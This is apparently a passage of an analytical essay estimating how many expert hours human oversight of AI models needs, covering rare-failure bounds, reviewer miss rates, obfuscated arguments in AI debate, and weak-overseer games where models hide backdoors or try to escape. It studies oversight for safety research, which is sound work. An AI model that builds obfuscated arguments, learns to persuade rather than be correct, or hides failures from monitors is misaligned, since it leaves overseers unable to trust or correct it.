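Few runs would consist entirely of high-stakes judgments. If a tenth of the judgments are high-stakes and we use the middle value for each kind, the average is 0.9 × 1.25 + 0.1 × 3.6, or about 1.5, and the 100,000 judgments take roughly 300,000 hours.

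## Rare failures and work that experts cannot judge

Those 300,000 hours would produce fairly reliable verdicts on 100,000 outputs, but if a model does something disastrous once in a million outputs, there is only about a 10% chance that the 100,000 include even one case. In the examples so far, N has depended on how much the model has to learn, but for a rare failure it depends on how small a risk the developer wants to rule out, which can require far more judgments. The formula is even less useful for outputs that experts misjudge no matter how long they look, because no number of hours is enough.

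### The rule of three

Suppose each output has the same small probability p of being a serious failure, and experts review n outputs chosen at random. The chance that the sample contains no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the experts find none, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which such a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

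p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require it when a trial has found no cases of a particular side effect. At two hours per review, it gives these totals:

| Upper bound on the failure rate | Clean reviews needed | Hours | Hours if reviewers catch half the failures |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
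| 1 in 100 | 300 | 600 | 1,200 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 | 12,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 6 million | 12 million |

Six million hours is 3,000 person-years, and the result would cover only the version of the model that experts reviewed. The rule also applies to subgroups, so a developer that wanted a separate bound of 1 in 10,000 for each of 100 fields would also need 6 million hours.

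A model that just meets the target will usually fail the test. If the true failure rate is 1 in 20,000, half the permitted rate, experts have only a 22% chance of finding no failures in 30,000 reviews. At 1 in 100,000, the chance is 74%. If the experts find one failure, they need about 47,000 reviews in total to establish the same bound.

### Failures that reviewers miss

The rule assumes that reviewers catch every failure they review. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the harms of medical treatments, advises asking how thorough the search was before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. If reviewers catch only a share s of the failures, the number of reviews needed rises to 3/(s × p).

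*Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating* gives a rough idea of s. Its 30 reviewers judged whether medical cases were adverse events, and a statistical model estimated that they caught 64% of the real ones on average, with individual reviewers ranging from 6% to 93%. If s is 64%, a bound of 1 in 10,000 takes about 47,000 reviews, or 94,000 hours.

Those reviewers also raised false alarms on about 17% of the cases that were not adverse events. At that rate, 47,000 reviews would produce about 8,000 false alarms, and someone would have to dismiss them all before calling the sample clean. At two hours each, dismissing them would add 16,000 hours. Nearly half the cases in the study were real adverse events, and reviewers who expect one failure in 10,000 outputs might well be less alert than the reviewers in the study.

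Having two independent readers review each output would catch 87% of failures, which cuts the sample to about 34,500 outputs but raises the total to 138,000 hours. If every failure has the same chance of being caught, reading a larger sample once takes fewer hours. If no reviewer can detect some kind of failure, s is zero for that kind and no sample is large enough to find it.

### Reviewing the suspicious cases

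A developer can save most of these hours by having a model flag suspicious outputs and sending experts a random sample of those. Let u be the share of outputs that the model flags and v the share of failures that fall among them. With reviewers who recognize every failure they see, a bound of p on the overall failure rate takes

n = 3u / (v × p)

clean reviews. If the model flags 1% of outputs and those include every failure, a bound of 1 in 10,000 takes 300 reviews, or 600 hours instead of 60,000. If they include half the failures, it takes 1,200 hours. If they include only 1%, the flags are no better than chance and the total is back to 60,000.

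The hours saved depend on v, which the expert reviews can't establish because nobody has looked at the other 99% of outputs. Bounding the failure rate among those outputs at 1 in 10,000 would again take nearly 30,000 random reviews. The developer could test the flagging by planting known failures. If the model flagged all 300 planted failures, the rule of three would put its miss rate below 1%, but only for failures like the planted ones.

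Mathematicians already have some experience with this kind of screening. Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) reports a search for counterexamples in 656 papers posted before August 2026. The search found major problems, meaning a central claim needed reworking, in 39 of them (about 6%). If an expert spent 40 hours on each paper, reading all 656 would take about 26,000 hours and reading the 39 would take 1,560. Checking only the counterexamples would probably be much faster. The search found nothing in 234 papers, but those could still contain mistakes it could not detect.

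Only 1.5% of 137 papers posted in August and September 2026 had major problems. Many mathematicians now run drafts through an AI model before posting them, which has probably improved the papers but also makes the remaining mistakes more likely to be ones that AI models miss. Penalizing an AI system in training for every flagged failure can lower v in the same way.

### When more time does not correct the verdict

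Giving experts more time per judgment corrects mistakes made in haste, but does little about mistakes caused by false beliefs or by facts the experts cannot observe. If experts misjudge 15% of outputs for these last two reasons, 100,000 judgments will include 15,000 such errors whether each judgment takes two hours (200,000 hours in total) or 40 hours (4 million hours in total). Adding second readers doesn't help either if they hold the same false beliefs or lack the same facts.

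Experts may not be able to judge a research proposal just by reading it. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), experts rated research ideas from people and from language models, and researchers then carried the ideas out. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the average effectiveness score before execution was 6.00 for the models' ideas and 4.83 for people's. Afterward, it was 4.13 for the models' ideas and 4.78 for people's. With only 43 ideas, the difference after execution is not statistically significant when each idea counts once. The study therefore does not show that people's ideas were better, but it suggests that the first ratings were a poor guide to the outcome. If each idea took 100 hours to carry out, testing all 43 would take 4,300 hours, which rereading the proposals could not replace.

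Training on such verdicts can make the problem worse, because if wrong but convincing answers are easier to produce than correct ones, the model learns to convince. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured something like this in everyday answers. After RLHF, the share of responses that got the evaluators' highest rating rose sharply to more than 80%, but misleading language also became more common. On questions about politics, weasel words increased by about 9.8% and empty rhetoric by 6.1%. This evidence doesn't concern experts at the limit of their abilities, so longer readings might have caught some of the misleading language.

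For some work, more expert time may not improve the verdict. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* argues that in philosophy and other conceptual work, spending much more effort does not produce a highly accurate answer. A model trained on human verdicts about such work might learn to approximate human judgment, including its errors.

### Obfuscated arguments

The savings from doubly-efficient debate depend on an opponent that can point to the wrong step, which is sometimes impossible. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes debates about physics questions with people as debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often construct what they call an obfuscated argument, a long argument that contained a fatal error but gave no clue to where it was.

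The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false but can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long, correct argument. In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument and finds that almost any step they check is correct.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two unknown primes. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors, picks some number X, and argues that there is no prime factor below X and none above X. One of those last two claims must be false, but a debater who could reliably tell which one could also factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a real debate, because the honest debater can prove by a much simpler method that factors exist. In their physics questions, the honest and dishonest arguments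 looked much more alike.

In their recipe for such an argument, the dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong, then argues that it supports the answer. If the answer is wrong, then after many repetitions the argument rests on a large number of false but plausible claims, and the debater doesn't know which ones are false.

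When an argument is obfuscated, the judge again needs the hours that debate was supposed to save. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one flaw in an unknown place, a judge who checks one random step has a 0.1% chance of finding it. To have a 95% chance, the judge must check 950 steps, which takes 79 hours at five minutes each. In the physics debates, the honest side also often could win only if the judge was at least 99% sure about a final claim, a requirement Barnes and Christiano considered probably unreasonable.

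An earlier paper, *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), describes a milder problem, in which a misleading argument takes so long to refute that the judge runs out of patience. Extra hours would solve that problem and also the 1,000-step case, though the latter would take many more, but some arguments are too long for anyone to read. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a calculation can be short in a form that an AI can judge, but too long for even the AI to write out in full in a form that people can judge.

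*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a way to avoid this problem. One model, the prover, breaks a problem into subclaims. Another, the estimator, estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true, without having to name the false one. If exactly one of 1,000 subclaims is false and neither model can tell which, the estimator can give each a 99.9% probability of being true. Together, those estimates imply one expected false subclaim, which is enough to reject an argument that needs every subclaim to be true.

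This result is theoretical and gives no estimate of how long human judges would need. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) still names obfuscated arguments as the main way its debate training could fail, although it expresses optimism about the new protocol. Experiments with simpler debates also give little reason to assume that debate would save many expert hours. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that debate did not significantly improve on asking a weak judge model directly, unless the debaters had information that the judge lacked.

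### Overseers weaker than the model they oversee

Nothing in H = N × t × r × k represents the gap in ability between the judge and the model. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure its effect. They had language models play games in which a Guard tries to catch or stop a Houdini, and gave each model separate Elo ratings for the two roles. Elo ratings come from chess and predict the result of a match:

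chance that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating) / 400)).

Equal ratings give the Guard a 50% chance, and a rating 400 points lower gives it 9%.

Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers. In their model, a player's rating at a particular game stays flat until the player is capable enough to play at all, then rises in a straight line, and becomes flat again when more ability no longer helps. In tic-tac-toe, for example, two perfect players always draw, even if one is much more capable in general. The positions and slopes of the lines for Guard and Houdini determine how capable a system a weaker overseer can oversee.

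The estimates below are for a gap of 400 points in general ability:

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Success rate |
|---|---|---:|
| Mafia | Identify the secret killer in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the correct side | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice hidden malicious behavior in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

A judge who guesses gets 50% in Debate, so the 51.7% is close to no oversight. These rates allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so two steps that each have a 70% chance of success both succeed only 49% of the time. Engels and colleagues chose the number of steps that gave the best result for each game.

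The games are too simple for the percentages to predict how a real developer would fare. For example, the backdoors were often obvious to people, and stronger models wrote working ones more often but did not hide them better. The Guards were also models rather than experts, and the study did not measure how much they would have benefited from extra time, so it gives no value for t or r.

In all the games except Backdoor Code, greater ability helped the Guard more than the Houdini. This is encouraging if trusted AI models do the overseeing, because they can improve along with the models they oversee. Human experts do not improve as quickly, so a success rate measured with today's experts and models may not hold for the next generation of models.

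### Specialists who can only rule answers out

Sometimes no single expert can judge an output, but several could each judge part of it. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, give the example of a cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient but can say the disease is not cardiovascular. They show how to measure a model's accuracy from such partial verdicts.

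Their method needs questions with K possible answers and a specialist for each. For every question, the developer picks one of the specialists at random and asks whether the answer lies in that person's field. A "yes" gives the correct answer and a "no" rules one answer out. If the model avoids the ruled-out answers in a share q of cases, its estimated accuracy is

A = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2).

With four options and q at 95%, the model is right about 85% of the time. Each "no" carries less information than a full answer, so the developer needs more of them. To match the precision of a given number of full answers, the number of "no" verdicts has to be larger by a factor of 1 + (K − 2)/A:

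| Possible answers | Model is right 80% of the time | Model is right 20% of the time |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 3.5 | 11 |
| 16 | 18.5 | 71 |
| 100 | 123.5 | 491 |

The method saves hours only if ruling out one field is faster than a full judgment by more than this factor. Suppose a full judgment takes two hours and ruling out one field takes ten minutes. With four options and a model that is right 80% of the time, the "no" verdicts equivalent to one full judgment take 35 minutes. With 16 options they take just over three hours, so a full judgment would be faster, provided someone could give one.

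In tests, the estimates were good when there were few options. On medical exam questions, 300 "no" verdicts gave an accuracy estimate of 92.7% for a model, the same as the full set of answers, with a typical error of 2.7 percentage points. On a small set of Japanese financial reports from 16 industries, the estimate was 10.8%, with a typical error of 16.5 points. Combining "no" verdicts with a few full answers was usually more precise than using either alone. Yin and colleagues also used the estimates to guide an automatic search for better ways to organize AI agents, and the resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on three benchmarks.

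The tests used only verdicts generated from known answers, so they do not show how long real specialists take or how often they are wrong. The method also measures a model's average accuracy more easily than it judges a particular output, and it is slow to find rare failures. If only "no" verdicts count, the method detects a wrong answer only when a specialist happens to rule out the option the model chose. With four options, bounding the error rate at 1 in 10,000 then takes 90,000 verdicts that reveal no error, or 15,000 hours at ten minutes each. Open-ended work, such as a research strategy, may not divide into a list of options.

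### Whether early systems will exceed their judges

A developer might go some time without facing outputs that experts cannot judge. If Shlegeris's cost argument in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* is right, the product formula still works for the first very powerful systems, and the difficulty is that t is large.

Mathematics provides some support. First Proof is a project that tests AI models on research problems whose solutions the problem setters already know. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that paid experts graded the second round in two days of intensive work, whereas reviewing a typical proof takes half a year or more. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) says that OpenAI initially thought its solution to one first-round problem was probably right, but changed its mind after reading the official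 commentary and other mathematicians' analysis.

A social media post gives a rough price for this kind of review. In October 2026, Mathstodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) wrote that a large AI company was willing to spend $5 million to have mathematicians read AI-generated papers. The user estimated about $7,000 per paper, or perhaps seven days of an expert's time. That implies about 700 papers and 40,000 hours, or 20 person-years, which a large developer can easily afford.

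DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, are much more pessimistic. They argue that mathematicians accept a proof through a social process of reading, criticizing and reusing it, and that AI can produce manuscripts faster than people can give them that attention. Ten times as many papers would take 400,000 hours, and some areas may not have enough specialists to supply their share at any price. But this objection concerns the supply of judges, and Shlegeris could accept it while still claiming that each proof can be judged.

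Mathematics is also a favorable case because a proof is either valid or not. Redwood Research expects that in some fields, checking a project that would take people several years could take years, or at least many months. AI help might not shorten that by much.

An experiment could test whether experts judge work more accurately when they have more time. A developer would collect outputs whose quality will become known later, such as forecasts or research proposals that someone will carry out, and give different experts different amounts of time to judge them. With 200 outputs, each judged once in one hour, once in 10 hours and once in 40 hours, the judging would take 10,200 hours. If accuracy rose from 70% to 95% with more time, experts could judge that kind of work when given enough hours. If it stayed near 70%, the extra hours would be wasted. Repeating the test with stronger models would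 show whether experts become less accurate as models improve, even with more time.

The need for experts also depends on whether good behavior carries over from work that people can judge to work that they can't. To test this, Redwood Research suggests limiting the quality of oversight or the length of tasks during training, then grading the model on harder work with better oversight. If models trained under weak oversight did almost as well as those trained under strong oversight, experts would not have to judge the hardest outputs directly. For philosophy and long-term strategy, where even the better grading may be unreliable, Redwood Research proposes testing on comparable problems in fields that people understand well, such as string theory, while keeping the known results out of the training data.

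## How much each assumption moves the total

Where experts can judge a model's work, H = N × t × r × k gives the hours. Doubling any of the four terms doubles the total, but some terms are more uncertain than others. The number of judgments could easily be ten times higher or lower than a reasonable guess. The number of readings per output has a narrower range. A second reader for every output would double the hours, but nobody expects a run to need 100 readings of each one.

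### Combining uncertain factors

A log-normal distribution suits quantities of this kind. The logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve, so a value ten times the median (the middle value) is as likely as one a tenth of it. The median is the geometric mean of the two ends of the range, which is the square root of their product. *The statistical basis of Fermi estimates* (2021) gives the population of Chile as an example. One million seems far too low and 100 million far too high. Their geometric mean is 10 million, and the actual figure is about 18 million.

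The ranges below are 90% ranges, with a 5% chance that the true value is lower and a 5% chance that it is higher. Let W be the width of a range in powers of ten, so that W is 3 for a range from 1,000 to 1 million. Taking logarithms turns the product N × t × r × k into a sum, and when independent quantities are added, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add too. For log-normal factors this gives

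W² = W_N² + W_t² + W_r² + W_k²

where W on the left is the width of the range for H.

The total is less uncertain than the separate ranges suggest. In an example from *expected value and uncertainty without full monte carlo*, three independent factors each have a high end 100 times the low end. The 90% range of their product covers a factor of about 2,900, rather than the factor of a million obtained by multiplying the three ratios, because the factors are unlikely to all be near the top of their ranges at once.

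*Explicit tracking of uncertainty increases the power of quantitative rule-of-thumb reasoning* (2014), a paper on estimates in cell biology, warns that simple rules for combining errors, such as this shortcut, can fail when distributions have other shapes or a calculation involves more than multiplication. The formula for H involves only multiplication, so the main concern here is the shape of the distributions.

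### An illustrative model

The ranges in this first model are round numbers chosen to show the method.

| Factor | 90% range | Middle | W | W² | Share of variance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| N, judgments per round | 1,000 to 1 million | 32,000 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 62% |
| t, hours per reading | 0.5 to 50 | 5 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 28% |
| r, readings per judgment | 1 to 5 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 3% |
| k, rounds | 1 to 10 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 7% |
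| H, total hours | 14,000 to 89 million | 1.1 million | 3.8 | 14.5 | 100% |

The middle estimate of 1.1 million hours is about 560 person-years. The range runs from 7 person-years to about 45,000.

*Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes uncertainty analysis, which measures how uncertain a result is, from sensitivity analysis, which identifies the inputs responsible. People often confuse the two. The last column shows the results of the sensitivity analysis. Each factor's share is the fraction by which we would expect the variance of log H to fall if we learned that factor's true value. For example, if N turned out to be exactly 32,000, the variance would fall by 62%, and the range for H would shrink to between 75,000 and 17 million hours.

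A log-normal distribution doesn't fit r and k perfectly. With these ranges, it gives each a 5% chance of being below 1, which is impossible because a judgment needs at least one reading and a collection needs at least one round. The error is small because r and k together account for only a tenth of the variance.

### Ranges based on the evidence

In published counts, N ranged from 10,000 to 1 million judgments over a whole run. Those counts already include every round of collection, so k is 1. Published timings for t ranged from 5 minutes to 40 hours. A reasonable range for r is 1.05 to 2.3. The low end is one reading plus a few quality checks, and the high end is two readings of everything plus a third for disagreements.

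| Factor | 90% range | Middle | Share of variance | Total hours if only this factor varies |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| N | 10,000 to 1 million | 100,000 | 35% | 28,000 to 2.8 million |
| t | 5 minutes to 40 hours | 1.8 hours | 64% | 13,000 to 6.2 million |
| r | 1.05 to 2.3 | 1.55 | 1% | 190,000 to 420,000 |

The middle estimate falls to about 280,000 hours, or 140 person-years, and the 90% range runs from 5,900 hours to 14 million hours. The largest source of uncertainty is now t, because the top of its range is 480 times the bottom, compared with 100 times for N.

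The last column shows how the total changes when one factor varies and the others stay at their middle values. Saltelli and colleagues found this practice in many published analyses and object that it misses most combinations of inputs. With ten inputs, it leaves more than 99% of the possibilities unexplored. It ranks the factors correctly here because their logarithms add up. But every range in that column is narrower than the range for the total, so reporting only the widest would understate the uncertainty.

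The ranking of N and t is fragile. t is the average time over all the judgments in a run, and it is unlikely to be as low as 5 minutes. If 99% of judgments take 5 minutes and 1% take 40 hours, the average is already 29 minutes. Raising the bottom of the range for t to half an hour makes N account for 52% of the variance and t for 47%, and increases the middle estimate to about 700,000 hours. The evidence shows that N and t both matter far more than r, but not which of the two matters more.

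A developer might have to repeat the whole collection as the model changes. Allowing the number of rounds, k, to range from 1 to 4 doubles the middle estimate to about 570,000 hours. But k adds little to the uncertainty, accounting for only 3% of the variance.

Splitting the total into factors has not made it more certain than a direct guess. *The statistical basis of Fermi estimates* suggests splitting a quantity only if the squared widths of the parts add up to less than the squared width of a direct guess. The figures that Hilton and his reader discussed ran from about 300 to 500,000 hours, a squared width of 10.4, while the squared widths of the evidence-based factors add up to 11.3. The comparison is loose because one of the two hour figures was a goal and the other an allowance. Splitting still helps because researchers can measure the factors separately.

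All these ranges are probably too narrow. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008) report in *Overconfidence in interval estimates* that when people give ranges they are 90% sure of, the true value typically falls inside only about half the time. They asked 43 information technology professionals and 92 university students 40 questions, half about the industry and half about the students' university, so each group was expert in one subject. The experts' ranges were better centered on the truth than the novices' but also narrower, and they contained the truth no more often.

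If the evidence-based ranges are really 50% ranges, the 90% range for the total runs from just over 20 hours to 3.6 billion. The low end is absurd, since 20 hours is too little time to spend even one minute on each of 10,000 outputs. Treating them as 80% ranges, a milder correction, gives roughly 2,000 to 41 million hours. Widening every factor's range in the same proportion does not change each factor's share of the variance.

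### When the factors move together

The calculation has assumed that knowing one factor reveals nothing about the others. In practice, costly judgments usually go with fewer of them, as in Greenblatt's plan to buy 1,000 judgments at ten hours each. Let ρ be the correlation between the logarithms of two factors. The squared width of the total then gains a term equal to 2ρ times the product of their widths. If ρ is −0.5 for N and t, the evidence-based model gives

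W² = 11.3 + 2 × (−0.5) × 2 × 2.68 = 5.9

and the range narrows to between 17,000 and 4.7 million hours. The middle estimate stays at 280,000.

Harder tasks can have the opposite effect by raising t and r together, since an output that takes days to read is also more likely to need a second opinion. With a correlation of 0.5 between those two factors, and N independent of both,

W² = 11.3 + 2 × 0.5 × 2.68 × 0.34 = 12.2

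and the range widens to between 5,100 and 16 million hours. The change is small because the range for r is narrow. Smith, Ryan and Evans (1992), in *The Effect of Neglecting Correlations When Propagating Uncertainty*, looked for rules about when an analyst can safely ignore a correlation. In this model the size of the extra term decides it. The correlation between N and t removes almost half of the variance, while the one between t and r adds only 8%.

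*Local Polynomial Estimation for Sensitivity Analysis on Models With Correlated Inputs* (2008) explains that when factors are correlated, their shares of the variance need not add up to 100%. The shares still show which factor would reduce the variance most if it were fixed. When N and t offset each other, learning t would remove 48% of the variance, but learning N would remove only 7%. Learning that a run needs a million judgments, for example, would suggest that each one is quick, so the total would remain nearly as uncertain as before. With the illustrative ranges, learning N would remove 47% and learning t only 3%, because the range for N is wider.

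Bukowski, Korn and Wartenberg (1995), in *Correlated Inputs in Quantitative Risk Assessment*, concluded that the choice of distribution probably matters more than whether an analyst includes correlations. Here, the two change the average total by about the same factor. With independent log-normal factors, the average is 4.5 million hours. If every value between the ends of each range is equally likely instead, the average rises to 17 million, because the average of N becomes 505,000 and the average of t becomes 20 hours. If the factors stay log-normal but N and t offset each other, the average falls to 1.2 million.

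An estimator also needs to explain the negative correlation between the number of judgments and the time each takes. If careful judgments teach a model more, it needs fewer of them, and an estimate of the hours required should include that offset. But if developers buy fewer judgments only because they can't afford more, the offset belongs in a forecast of what they will buy. Including it in an estimate of the hours required would then make that estimate too low.

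### Comparing the total with the hours available

Whether oversight looks affordable depends on the supply of hours. The last three columns give the chance that the available hours are enough.

| Hours available | Cost at $100 an hour | Illustrative model | Evidence-based model | Evidence-based, N and t offsetting |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10,000 | $1 million | 4% | 8% | 2% |
| 1 million | $100 million | 48% | 70% | 77% |
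| 100 million | $10 billion | 95% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

A developer would almost certainly run short with 10,000 expert hours and almost certainly have enough with 100 million, though 100 million is more than the whole industry seems to have bought in 2025. With one million hours, the answer depends on the assumptions. The developer would have about an even chance of having enough under the illustrative ranges, but would probably have enough under the evidence-based ones.

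A large developer could afford a million expert hours. At Mercor's average of $90 an hour, they would cost $90 million. That is about 45 days of spending at the $2 million a day that *When you go from $2 million a month* (Brazeal and Shimozawa, 2026) gave in May, or about 23 days at the $4 million a day that the company reported in November.

The kind of expert hired can also change the conclusion. At the $400 an hour that PYMNTS reported for attorneys, $100 million buys 250,000 hours, compared with a million hours at $100 an hour. In the evidence-based model, this lowers the chance of having enough expert hours from 70% to 48%.

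The point at which oversight stops being affordable is easy to calculate. If A is the number of hours available, the limit is

N × t = A / (r × k).

With r at 1.55 and k at 1, the longest average reading time a developer can afford is:

| Hours available | 10,000 judgments | 100,000 judgments | 1 million judgments |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10,000 | 39 minutes | 4 minutes | 23 seconds |
| 1 million | 65 hours | 6.5 hours | 39 minutes |
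| 100 million | 6,450 hours | 645 hours | 65 hours |

The limit of a million hours covers about 320,000 judgments if each reading takes two hours, but only 16,000 if each takes 40.

Suppose a developer has a million expert hours and needs 100,000 judgments, so that each reading can take up to 6.5 hours. If judging time grows with task length as the GDPval and book-summary timings suggest (an exponent b of about 0.9), it reaches that limit when tasks take a professional about 28 hours. If b is 0.5 and the curve still passes through the GDPval average, it reaches the limit at about 85 hours. The developer could therefore judge work that takes a few days, or perhaps two weeks, but not work that takes several months.

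Looking for rare failures takes additional hours. Ruling out failures more common than one in a million would take six million hours of random reviews, which would exceed a supply of a million hours whatever the values of N and t.

### Common errors

A cautious estimator may use a high value for every factor and multiply them. In the evidence-based model this gives

1,000,000 × 40 × 2.3 = 92 million hours,

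nearly seven times the top of the 90% range. The chance that the true total is higher is about 0.7%, even though each factor had a 5% chance of exceeding its high value. Bogen (1994), in *A Note on Compounded Conservatism*, describes this effect in estimates of health risk, and Cullen (1994), in *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, compares ways to measure it. It gets worse with more uncertain factors. Multiplying the high values in the illustrative model gives 2.5 billion hours, and the chance of exceeding that is about 0.2%.

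Multiplying the high values would give the correct upper end only if all the factors rose and fell together. *Conservative Uncertainty Propagation in Environmental Risk Assessments* (1995) therefore criticizes worst-case analysis as strongly biased, but also warns that simulations can be too optimistic when nobody knows how the inputs are correlated. It proposes calculating bounds that assume nothing about the correlations. A simpler precaution is to report the range both with and without a plausible correlation.

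Quoting only the middle value hides the risk of a shortage. There is a 30% chance that oversight would need more than a million hours, but someone who compares a supply of a million with only the middle value of 280,000 would conclude that oversight needs less than a third of what is available.

*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) shows how misleading it can be to multiply single best guesses when estimating how many civilizations our galaxy contains. In its example, the chance of intelligent life arising at a given star is the product of nine factors, each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. Using the middle value of 0.1 for each gives one chance in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100 with intelligent life, and the chance that it has none is practically zero. When Sandberg and colleagues instead drew each factor at random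 from its range, the galaxy was empty 21% of the time.

The middle value also differs from the average. For a log-normal quantity,

average = middle value × e^(σ²/2)

where σ² is the variance of its natural logarithm. In the evidence-based model, σ² is 5.5 and the average is 4.5 million hours, 16 times the middle estimate. A developer planning one run may care more about the middle, but the average is the correct figure for expected cost. It depends heavily on the unlikely extremes, because almost half of it comes from totals above 92 million hours. If an estimator doesn't believe in totals that high, a comment on *making better estimates with scarce information* suggests setting a maximum. Counting every total above 92 million as exactly 92 million lowers the average to about 3.1 million hours.

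Estimators can also mix authoring with review, as some job descriptions do. Mercor's advertisement on jobRxiv, *Mathematics Domain Expert*, asks for one person to review model outputs, write problems and reference proofs, and design benchmarks. If experts on such contracts worked a million hours and spent a third of them on review, using the full million as H would triple the estimate. The error grows when the total is scaled up. Suppose a run takes 280,000 review hours and 100,000 authoring hours. Judging twice as many outputs on the same tasks doubles only the review hours, which raises the combined total to 660,000. Doubling the authoring hours as well would give 760,000.

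Dividing a budget by a wage gives only the hours a developer can afford, so it can't show whether those hours are enough. To find that out, the estimator has to choose N, t, r and k independently of the budget.

That independence is hard to maintain. Saltelli and colleagues cite the economist Edward Leamer's observation that honestly accounting for uncertainty can produce an inconveniently wide range, which may tempt modelers to adjust the inputs until the result looks better. Someone who knows that a million hours are available could lower the top of the range for t from 40 hours to 6, perhaps arguing that no developer would pay for longer reviews. This would raise the estimated chance that a million hours is enough from 70% to 87%, even though the model's work would be no easier to judge.
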